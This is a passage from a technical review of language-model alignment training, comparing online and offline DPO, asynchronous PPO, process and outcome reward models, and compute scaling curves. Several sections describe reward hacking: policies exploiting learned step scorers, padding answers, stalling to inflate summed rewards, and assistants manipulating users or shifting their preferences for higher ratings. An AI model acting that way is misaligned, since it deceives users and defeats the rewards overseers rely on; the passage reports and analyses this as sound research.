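Training on fresh samples also caused problems. On WildChat, responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the researchers had to use a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of the policy. In mathematics, responses sometimes became very short and the reward fell. This was more likely when the reference model stayed fixed instead of being updated along with the generator. The policy's choice of next token also became much more predictable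 during refreshed training on mathematics, which reduces the variety of solutions it can learn from. Adding a term to the loss did not reliably prevent this.

Updating the reference model during training, as the iterative version of GRPO does, loosens the KL constraint. In experiments that did this, the looser constraint may also account for some of the gain from a smaller $s$.

Fresh samples improve a policy only on what the reward measures. After online DPO on WildChat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the researchers trained one policy on both chat and math prompts, with the reward for each, it scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, about as well as or better than the policies trained on one task.

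### What the extra freshness costs

Each of these runs used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generating responses, but Lanchantin and colleagues don't present the comparison as compute-matched.

In the earlier worked example, where every model has $P$ parameters and every response has $T$ tokens, GRPO with eight responses uses $96PT$ of computation per prompt, of which $32PT$ goes to generating and scoring the responses. Online DPO can generate and score eight responses too but run the reference model and the update on only two, which brings the total to $48PT$. If it performs as well as GRPO, it does so with half the computation per prompt. Training on two responses instead of eight also reduces the memory needed for an update.

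Semi-online DPO needs the same 48PT, since each update still uses new responses, but it saves time. With $s = 10$, the generator can write the responses for ten updates in one large, efficient batch without waiting for new weights. The time saved depends on how well the system runs generation and training in parallel.

Offline DPO saves computation when it can reuse its pairs. Over four passes through the prompts, offline DPO generates and scores pairs once and trains on them four times, which takes 96PT per prompt, while online DPO takes 192PT. Taking the pairs from an existing dataset would lower the offline figure to 64PT. With a single pass, offline DPO takes 48PT if it has to generate its own pairs, the same as online DPO.

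### Training while the next responses are being written

Asynchronous training generates responses and updates the policy at the same time, so neither process waits for the other. However, the policy always learns from responses generated by an earlier version of itself. Noukhovitch and colleagues developed an asynchronous form of RLHF to remove the waiting from the standard pipeline.

*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the delay affects PPO. When responses could come from five training steps earlier (a staleness of 5), the reward rose more slowly per step and the final model was worse. The slower rise might be acceptable if each step took much less time, but the lower final quality is a more serious problem.

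This seems to conflict with the DPO results, where samples with an average age of 4.5 updates did little harm and, in mathematics, an average age of almost 50 did none. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. DPO's loss is less sensitive to where its samples come from, and a single PPO step can contain several updates, so five steps may change the policy more than five updates would. Yan and colleagues were also arguing for a competing system, which gave them a reason to show the weaknesses of asynchronous training.

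The OPPO system reduces waiting in two other ways. First, the reward model starts processing a response while the policy is still generating it. The reward model receives the text in chunks, but its final score still depends on the complete response, so this overlap doesn't change the PPO update.

OPPO also starts more responses than it needs and trains on those that finish first. With a batch size of 112 and eight extra prompts, for example, the policy starts 120 responses and the update uses the first 112 to finish. The remaining eight continue in the next step, which saves the work already done on them. However, a response that continues after an update contains text from two versions of the policy, which introduces some staleness. OPPO adjusts the number of extra prompts during training and aims to reduce it towards zero as learning levels off.

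Yan and colleagues compared OPPO with the PPO implementation in TRL, a widely used training library. With OPPO, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward on Stack Exchange questions in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300. A 3-billion-parameter model took 5,200 minutes instead of 13,000. At each training step, the reward was nearly the same in both systems. On these tasks, removing idle time made PPO about twice as fast while keeping most samples fresh, so developers don't necessarily have to accept old samples to train faster. However, the comparison measured quality by the training reward, not by a separate evaluation of the answers.

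### The same comparison with a fixed scoring budget

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) provides a test outside language. The researchers trained Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, to produce better structures for the protein calmodulin. An oracle scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the known structure. In practice such a score may require days of simulation or laboratory work, so the researchers gave each method a fixed number of oracle calls.

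Offline DPO used all its calls on structures from the original model, formed pairs once and trained until the results converged. Online DPO divided the calls among several rounds and generated each round's structures with the latest version of the model. With 100 calls, the two did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of calls tested.

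Scoring more of the original model's structures therefore didn't help offline DPO. It did worse than generating structures with the original model and keeping the best tenth, which scored about 0.60. Online DPO was also faster at the largest budget, taking about an hour and a half per run. Offline DPO took almost 22 hours, probably because it had to train to convergence on a large fixed set.

Both versions used the same number of scores, which makes this comparison fairer than most in one respect. But Kalisz and colleagues reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each online round, which loosened the KL constraint. As in the mathematics experiments, part of the gain may have come from this. The figures also come from one protein and an oracle that compares each prediction with the right answer, whereas a reward model for language can be wrong.

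### Coverage

One explanation for these results is that a fixed dataset contains too few of the responses the policy might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses this through coverage, which is how well the training data represent those responses. According to Swamy and colleagues, the paper proves that offline methods such as DPO need better coverage than online RLHF, because without it they can't keep the policy close to the reference model.

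A variant of the earlier example with three responses shows why. The reference model now gives the first two a probability of 49.5% each and the third 1%, and the dataset again contains only one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. Consider two policies that never produce the second response:

| | First response | Third response | DPO loss | KL divergence | Penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ |
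|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Policy B | 1% | 99% | 0 | 4.51 | 0.45 |

The DPO loss is zero for both policies because it depends only on the first two responses. An online method samples from the policy, so 99% of its samples from policy B would be the third response, and it would penalize the increase in that response's probability. Policy A would then have the higher objective value unless the reward model scored the third response at least 0.4 points above the first.

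That condition matters because the reward model was not trained on any comparison that includes the third response either. If it overrates that response by more than 0.4 points, online training also favours policy B. Sampling makes the KL penalty effective on new responses, but the reward model still has to generalise to them.

Coverage can't explain the whole difference. HyPO, a method built on the coverage result, adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues report that such a penalty doesn't completely close the gap to online methods. They also note that SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference model.

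### Why sampling can help without new information

Fresh samples help even when a reward model supplies the labels, which is surprising because the reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO could have used directly. If the reward model is the only judge of new responses, they can't add information about what people prefer. This is an instance of the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing data can't add information about their source.

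Swamy and colleagues prove a formal version of this. Every policy implies a reward function through its log-probabilities, as in the derivation of DPO. If a separate reward model can represent exactly these reward functions, training it on comparisons is the same maximum likelihood problem as training the policy with DPO. Perfect reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then produces the policy that DPO would have found. This holds for any number of comparisons, but it assumes exact optimisation, and the version with a reference model also assumes that the policy can represent the best solution.

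Their experiments show that practice is different. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons of summaries. For offline DPO, they trained the policy directly on these comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and they used the DPO loss to train it on the two that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates, and GPT-4o judged the results. The online version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

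Swamy and colleagues use "online" in a weaker sense than the Llama experiments do. Their policy seems to have generated its responses once at the start of a round rather than after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues would call the first round offline DPO, because all the samples come from the starting policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore show a benefit from replacing other models' responses with the policy's own, and the Llama experiments show a further benefit from refreshing those responses as the policy changes.

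Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the gap:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training makes more updates | Gave both versions the same number | Online still did better |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Used the same regulariser in both versions | Online still did better |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training | Almost no improvement |
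| Reward models make better use of varied data | Used only pairs written by one supervised model | An online round still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Compared them with DPO's implicit reward | They did better even on familiar data |

The last result leaves the puzzle unsolved, because it is unclear why two models with the same starting point and data should differ on familiar examples. The test with pairs from one supervised model is also less conclusive than it seems. The first online round, which started from that model, only matched offline DPO. Its advantage disappeared when the fixed pairs already came from the policy, which fits Tang and colleagues' view that a policy learns more from its own samples.

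Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call the generation-verification gap. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model can learn from a few complete routes that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but it needs examples at every square to learn directly from comparisons which way to turn.

The same difference exists between a reward model and a policy. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to everything that could follow. In the simplest case, with $\beta = 1$ and no preference for the reference model's responses, the value of adding a token to a partial response is

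$$Q(\text{partial response}, \text{token}) = \log \sum_y e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum covers every complete response that begins with that text and that token. Suppose token A leads to two possible responses with rewards of 3 and 0, and token B leads to two with rewards of 1 each. The values are 3.05 for A and 1.69 for B, so the best policy chooses A about 80% of the time. A reward model needs only the four rewards. The policy also needs the right sum for each token, and in a real response the number of possible endings is enormous.

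DPO learns the policy directly, so it has to learn these sums from the comparisons. Online training first learns the simpler reward and then uses computation to find a policy that scores well on it. The samples help work out what the reward implies for each token, but they add no information about preferences. On this account, the theorem fails in practice because neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when they can represent both.

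If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should do it well. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and that much larger ones did no better. This is indirect evidence that judging summaries is simple, since parameter count is only a rough guide to the complexity of what a model has learned.

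The puzzle doesn't arise when the labels come from outside the comparisons. In the mathematics experiments, the checker had the correct answer, so every mark on a new solution gave the policy new information. The protein oracle's feedback did the same. These experiments are strong evidence that fresh samples help, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from the generation-verification gap or simply from feedback on the policy's current mistakes.

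### When fresh samples should not help

If this explanation is right, online training should have little advantage when judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which leave a policy hardly any possible endings to consider. GPT-4o compared the summaries in place of people. An online round raised the win rate over offline DPO by at most about one point, far less than with full-length summaries.

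They then returned to ordinary summaries but used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. To score summaries exactly, a reward model would have to store the human summary for every post, and a model that had stored those summaries could copy them. An online round gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

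Both results match the prediction, but each test changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful feedback. The explanation predicts something close to this, but so do other theories.

Enough preference data should also remove the advantage. If the comparisons showed which token was best in every situation, even a perfect reward model would add nothing. The gap in the summarisation experiment stayed about the same as the dataset grew, so the available data were probably far from enough.

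Fresh samples are useful only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats a human demonstration as the preferred response and a new sample from the policy as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss makes the same update on average as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the fresh samples have no effect on the average update. Pushing down the policy's samples regardless of their quality is like running REINFORCE with the same reward for every response, which on average leaves the policy unchanged.

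For short outputs with plenty of comparisons, offline DPO may therefore give the same result with less computation. Based on this explanation, Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in conversations with many turns and for agents that plan over many steps, where choosing each action is much harder than judging the outcome. However, they tested only summaries.

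## Does feedback on single steps give better alignment than feedback on whole responses?

In the baker's problem, a process reward model (PRM) can give the step "4 × 12 = 42" a low score, while an outcome reward gives the whole answer a 0. That extra detail takes a lot of computation. In the earlier example, automatically labelling one ten-step solution took 36 times as much computation as generating it. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the policy ends up better or learns faster.

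In mathematics, policies trained with feedback on each step have reached about the same final accuracy as policies trained with feedback on outcomes. The evidence that step-level feedback helps is stronger for open-ended text, but it comes from only a few experiments.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a dataset of school word problems. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one mistake in the written reasoning.

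In one problem, a model had to calculate how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number. The answer of 12 is right, so an outcome reward gives this solution full marks.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used expert iteration, in which the policy generates many solutions and then learns to imitate the best ones. They tried three ways of choosing what to imitate. The simplest kept solutions with a correct final answer. The second kept the solution, out of 96, that scored highest on an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will reach the correct answer. The third used a process reward model (PRM) to pick the best of 96 candidates for each step. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions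 and selected one.

| Starting point | Feedback during reinforcement learning | Selection at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
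| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The common summary that process feedback reduces reasoning errors but not wrong answers comes from the first two rows. The process feedback there, however, was a set of human solutions to imitate. The last two rows compare the two reward models directly, and the PRM had no advantage on either measure. The standard error of each final-answer figure is about 0.9 points. The trace-error figures are less certain because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed.

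The outcome reward model did well because it had learned to judge steps. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. The process reward model was also not fully independent of the outcome model, since it started from the outcome model's weights and was then trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions.

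Uesato and colleagues point out that outcome feedback may work unusually well in mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In a conversation, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For example, a model that manipulates its users may receive higher satisfaction ratings.

### Choosing an answer and training a policy

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provided stronger evidence for step labels. The team, from OpenAI, collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to train a process reward model (PRM) based on GPT-4. The PRM chose among many solutions to each problem, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%,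 the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. These models all trained on the same solutions, with labels from the large PRM instead of people. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only information they added to outcome labels was the mistake's location. Process supervision still did better at every dataset size. Its lead remained when the outcome labels also came from the large PRM, which catches solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

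These experiments tested the reward model without training the policy. To select answers, a reward model only has to rank solutions from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and it soon writes solutions unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model that is better at selecting answers may therefore be worse for training a policy.

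Uesato and colleagues did train policies and found no advantage for the PRM, but they had about 10,000 step labels and easier problems. Neither experiment tested how training a policy with a PRM built from 800,000 step labels would have affected the policy.

### A comparison on a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, count the process reward model's computation as part of the training budget. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics with GRPO and divided the operations in each run among generating rollouts, updating the policy and evaluating rewards. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

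The main comparison used a 3-billion-parameter policy and five rewards:

- The sparse reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- The structured reward adds points for the format and shape of the answer.
- The dense reward gives partial credit for a numerically close answer.
- The proxy PRM combines the outcome with an inexpensive approximation of step scores.
- The real PRM is a 7-billion-parameter model that scores each step.

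Wilhelm and Kao did 27 runs for each reward, one for each combination of three compute budgets and nine LoRA matrix sizes. They then tested saved policies on 250 problems from GSM8K and 250 from MATH-500. A separate judge also rated the quality of the reasoning for three of the rewards. The table gives the best result for each reward among the settings they evaluated.

| Reward | Share of computation spent on updates | Accuracy | Reasoning quality |
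|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 72% | 0.708 | – |
| Structured | 72% | 0.698 | – |
| Dense | 72% | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Proxy PRM | 45% | 0.708 | 0.767 |
| Real PRM | 44% | 0.714 | 0.761 |

The real PRM beat the sparse reward by 0.006, or three problems out of 500. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance, and choosing the best setting for each reward makes a chance difference more likely. The rule-based dense reward scored higher than the real PRM on reasoning quality, and highest overall on that measure.

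The PRM had more than twice as many parameters as the policy, so scoring a token took more than twice as much computation as generating it. Based on parameter counts, about 39% of the compute in the real PRM run went to scoring and 17% to rollouts, compared with 28% for rollouts under rule-based rewards. With the same total compute, a PRM run can therefore generate only about 60% as many tokens as a rule-based run. The real PRM may have improved the policy more per token, but the compute needed for scoring offset any such benefit.

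Updates take a lower share of the computation with a PRM almost entirely because scoring takes more. The ratio of update computation to rollout computation was about 2.6 with either kind of reward, so the lower share does not show that a policy needs less training with a PRM, a misreading Wilhelm and Kao also warn against. In a separate experiment with three model sizes, they tried to predict a run's reward from the share of its computation used for updates, but a constant prediction did better on average than any of their curves.

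This study is a weak test of step-level credit because the policy generated only two responses per prompt, so the size of the gap between their scores did not affect GRPO's updates. Wilhelm and Kao describe each reward as a single number, so the PRM's step scores seem to have affected only which response scored higher. If so, the experiment compared ways of judging whole solutions and did not test whether penalizing only the wrong step helps.

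### Open-ended text

The detoxification experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of reward timing better than the mathematics experiments do, because the sentence-level rewards and the single final reward trained the policy toward the same goal.

The starting model, GPT-2 large, had a toxicity score of 0.192, averaged over the most toxic of four responses to each prompt. Training with a single reward at the end of each response reduced the score to 0.130. Sentence-level rewards reduced it to 0.081 in fewer training steps, and the text stayed more fluent by an automatic measure. However, the same detector supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its errors. Sentence-level training also ran the detector several times per response.

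In the question-answering experiment, people compared 200 answers from a policy trained with fine-grained rewards to answers from a policy trained on ordinary preferences. They preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. This difference of 12 answers could be due to chance. The fine-grained policy had a clearer lead on completeness, at 19.5% to 9.5%.

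But Wu and colleagues scored only completeness over the whole answer, so separating the kinds of error may have helped more than locating them. The baseline was also weak, since its preference reward model matched human preferences on only 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model was right on 70.9%. The finer feedback added little time. Annotators spent about six minutes per question with either kind, and the extra reward models lengthened training by roughly 1%.

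*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reward parts of a response without asking people to label them. The method splits the text where the starting model is very uncertain about the next token, assuming that tokens within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. A reward model scores each segment, and the average score replaces the whole-response score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so ordinary comparisons between responses are enough to train the reward model. PPO then spreads each segment's reward evenly over its tokens.

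They compared this with rewards for tokens, sentences and whole responses, using PPO each time. The figures are percentage win rates on AlpacaEval (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard.

| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Phi-3.1-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.89 | 25.1 | 14.93 | 14.5 | 16.31 | 10.4 |
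| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 19.39 | 19.5 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 26.19 | 28.5 | 25.11 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 22.48 | 23.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |

Segment rewards did best in every column, beating whole-response rewards by 3 to 12 points. Token rewards, though finer, did worse than segment rewards in every column and worse than whole-response rewards on one test. Yin and colleagues explain that a token is often a fragment of a word, so its value depends on what comes next.

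The gain came from distributing the reward over the response, rather than from the segment model scoring responses more accurately. When the researchers used the same model to give each response a single score, the gain disappeared, with results of 27.15 and 30.9 on Phi-3-mini.

The segment-level result also depended on careful rescaling of the scores. A segment's score varies with its position in the response, and Yin and colleagues corrected for this. With simpler rescaling or none, the AlpacaEval score fell to between 17 and 21, well below the whole-response result. A developer who adds segment rewards to an existing PPO system could easily make it worse.

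### What theory predicts

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about coverage, outcome feedback does not require far more data than step-level feedback. Many researchers had assumed that it must, because outcome feedback gives only one number for a long sequence of decisions. The paper's method takes trajectories with only a total reward and finds a step-level reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match those totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use $\hat r$.

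Reward estimates that are right for whole trajectories can be wrong for single steps, but the errors can still cancel when a new policy combines the steps differently. Suppose there are two ways to do the first half of a trajectory, A and B, that lead to the same situation, and two ways to finish from there, C and D. If the estimated totals are right for AC, AD, BC and BD, the errors on A and B must be equal, and the errors on C and D must both be the opposite. For example, if A is one point too high, B is too, and C and D are each one point too low, so the errors cancel in every combination a new policy could choose.

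The theorem makes this precise for trajectories of $H$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{off}})\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which any action in any situation is more common under the new policy $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, the policy that collected the data.

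In a task with 20 steps and two options at each step, the data might come from a policy that chooses at random, while the new policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect the situation at each step, every action becomes at most twice as common, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}} = 2$. The trajectory that always takes the first option becomes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as common. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback depended on the larger number.

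Language models don't benefit from this reduction. The situation before each token includes all the previous text, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. At the last step, the situation and action together make up the entire response, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is also about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO. Process supervision has the same coverage problem, so it still has no fundamental advantage under the theorem, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either kind of feedback. A real reward model would have to learn that differently worded solutions are similar, which the theorem doesn't cover.

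The "polynomial factors" can also be large. The error bound grows with $H^{3/2}$, so a trajectory ten times as long needs 1,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. This is an upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether a better analysis could lower it. The paper extends the result to preferences between trajectories, where the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

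The theorem covers learning from a fixed dataset, and learning through exploration can be harder. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from final rewards when coverage is good. They also construct a two-step task where learning from the final reward requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features in the reward. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need an amount that grows roughly with $d^2$. Outcome feedback is therefore not always enough, even for short tasks.

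The algorithm estimates the rewards and the value of future actions together. A simpler method that fits the reward first and explores afterwards can get stuck and never collect the data that would correct its mistake. The standard RLHF pipeline also fits its reward model first, although it doesn't explore in the same way.

### Why steps can still help in practice

A method that needs only polynomially more data can still be much slower, because outcome rewards are noisy. Suppose a response has ten steps and each adds an independent score with a standard deviation of 1. The total has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so training on totals needs ten times as many samples as training on the first step's own score to tell which of two versions of that step is better. An accurate critic can remove much of this noise, but training one also takes samples and computation.

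On long tasks, success may also be too rare to learn from. If the policy gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly 35% of the time, and about 97% of GRPO groups of eight contain both successes and failures. For a 50-step solution, the success rate is 0.5%, and only about 4% of groups contain a success. The other 96% give no training signal if only the final answer is rewarded. Step scores would identify the correct steps, which make up most of each failed attempt.

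Neither advantage would show up clearly in the mathematics experiments described above, because school problems take only a few steps and the policies already solved many of them before reinforcement learning.

Step feedback can also catch reasoning errors in responses that reach the right answer, as in the face-mask problem. This matters most when people rely on the reasoning, for example in teaching. Uesato and colleagues found that sounder reasoning seemed to help reward models recognise unreliable answers. When systems could decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell fivefold for models fine-tuned on human solutions but only threefold for models trained on final answers alone.

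They also make a safety argument that their experiments did not test. An assistant trained on a user's overall satisfaction can earn more reward by changing what the user wants, so that later requests are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it. However, an assistant trained this way also has less reason to plan ahead, and encouraging planning was the argument for judging whole conversations.

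### When the policy exploits the step scores

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, and reported that the attempt was unsuccessful. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning. It also had trouble judging whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. DeepSeek also objected that a policy will learn to exploit a learned PRM, and that retraining the PRM then takes more computation. It considered PRMs useful for ranking finished responses, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

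One form of exploitation comes from adding up step scores. Suppose that a PRM estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, as Math-Shepherd's labels do, and that this chance is 0.6 before the first step. The policy can collect more reward by stalling than by solving the problem:

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
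| Wrong, eight steps | 0.7 seven times, then 0 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

Rewarding the change in the chance of success removes this incentive, because the changes always add up to the final result minus the initial estimate. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward for each step is its advantage under any fixed policy, the best policy is the same as under the true reward. Rewarding each step with the expected final result itself can lead to a worse policy.

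This answers only part of DeepSeek's objection. The proof requires accurate estimates in every situation a policy might reach, but a policy exploits the estimates by finding situations where they are wrong.

The experiments show some signs that finer rewards can lead models to pad their answers. In tests by Yin and colleagues, sentence-level rewards produced answers about 21% longer than whole-response rewards. They raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by almost 4 points but lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.5 points. Segment-level rewards raised both win rates with answers only 4% longer, so finer rewards do not always lead to padding.

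The real PRM in Wilhelm and Kao's experiment caused no visible loss of accuracy either. But the longest schedule they list for their smallest model has only 140 updates, and their larger models had fewer. DeepSeek was concerned about training on a much larger scale.

A PRM can also fail on problems unlike those it learned from. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which existing PRMs usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General-purpose language models did better than the PRMs when asked to critique a solution step by step, but they are much slower because they have to generate their assessments as text.

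Another response is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back the problem that automatic answer checking had removed, because a policy can exploit a learned judge of steps just as it can one of answers. Its method derives a check for each operation from the operation's declared input and output types, so it needs no step labels.

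A check of this kind is hard to exploit but may test very little. In the baker's problem, a check of types alone would accept 42 as the product of 4 and 12 because 42 is a whole number. Recalculating the product would expose the mistake, but this works only for steps a program can carry out. No program can calculate whether a paragraph of advice is tactful or a summary leaves out the main point, so feedback on the parts of open-ended responses still depends on people or on models that a policy can learn to exploit.

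## Does the better method depend on the size of the budget?

A method that does better in a short training run can do worse in a long one. Most experiments that compare alignment methods use a single budget, so they can't show whether more computation would change the ranking. Researchers have measured how performance grows with the budget mainly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. When a policy is trained on human preferences, though, more training past some point makes its answers worse.

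### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share of correct answers followed a curve that rises and then levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

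Here $C$ is the computation spent, in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting score. $A$ is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the midpoint, where the policy has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, the policy has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of the midpoint and 91% at ten times the midpoint. With $B = 2$, the figures are 1% and 99%, so a steeper curve rises more slowly at first but gets close to the ceiling sooner.

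The researchers tested the formula on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted it to the first half of the run, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half closely followed the predicted curve. When they fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data, it predicted that the policy would eventually solve every problem.

They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because scores early in training often don't follow the curve. That is about ten times the 152 GPU-hours Jin and colleagues estimated for their GRPO run. The hardware and response lengths differed, but many published comparisons probably end before the training stage these curves describe.

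### When the curves cross

In a made-up example, two methods both start at 0.2 and have $B = 1$. The low-compute method has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the high-compute method has a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 4,000.

| GPU-hours | Cheap method | Costly method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 11,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
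| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The low-compute method would score higher in an experiment at 1,000 GPU-hours, and the high-compute method would score higher at 20,000, so a comparison at one budget can't rank the two methods in general. The better method also depends on the target score. The low-compute method reaches 0.5 in 3,000 GPU-hours and the high-compute method in 6,000, but to reach 0.58 the low-compute method needs 19,000 GPU-hours and the high-compute method about 12,700.

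Khatri and colleagues report fitted values for a case in which the better batch size depends on the budget. Their default recipe trained on batches of 768 responses and had a ceiling of 0.610 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. The 100,000-hour run used batches of 2,048, which raised the ceiling to 0.645 but moved the midpoint to 10,909. If both curves started at 0.2, they would cross at about 45,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 hours the smaller batch would score 0.58 and the larger 0.41, so a developer who stopped there would reject the larger batch even though it does better in the long run. The ceilings differ by only 0.035, though, and repeated runs of one recipe suggest an error of about 0.02 in each.

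Every recipe in that study generates new responses during training, so the study has no curve for DPO. The closest evidence is the protein experiment by Kalisz and colleagues, where online DPO outperformed offline DPO only with a larger budget of oracle calls.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

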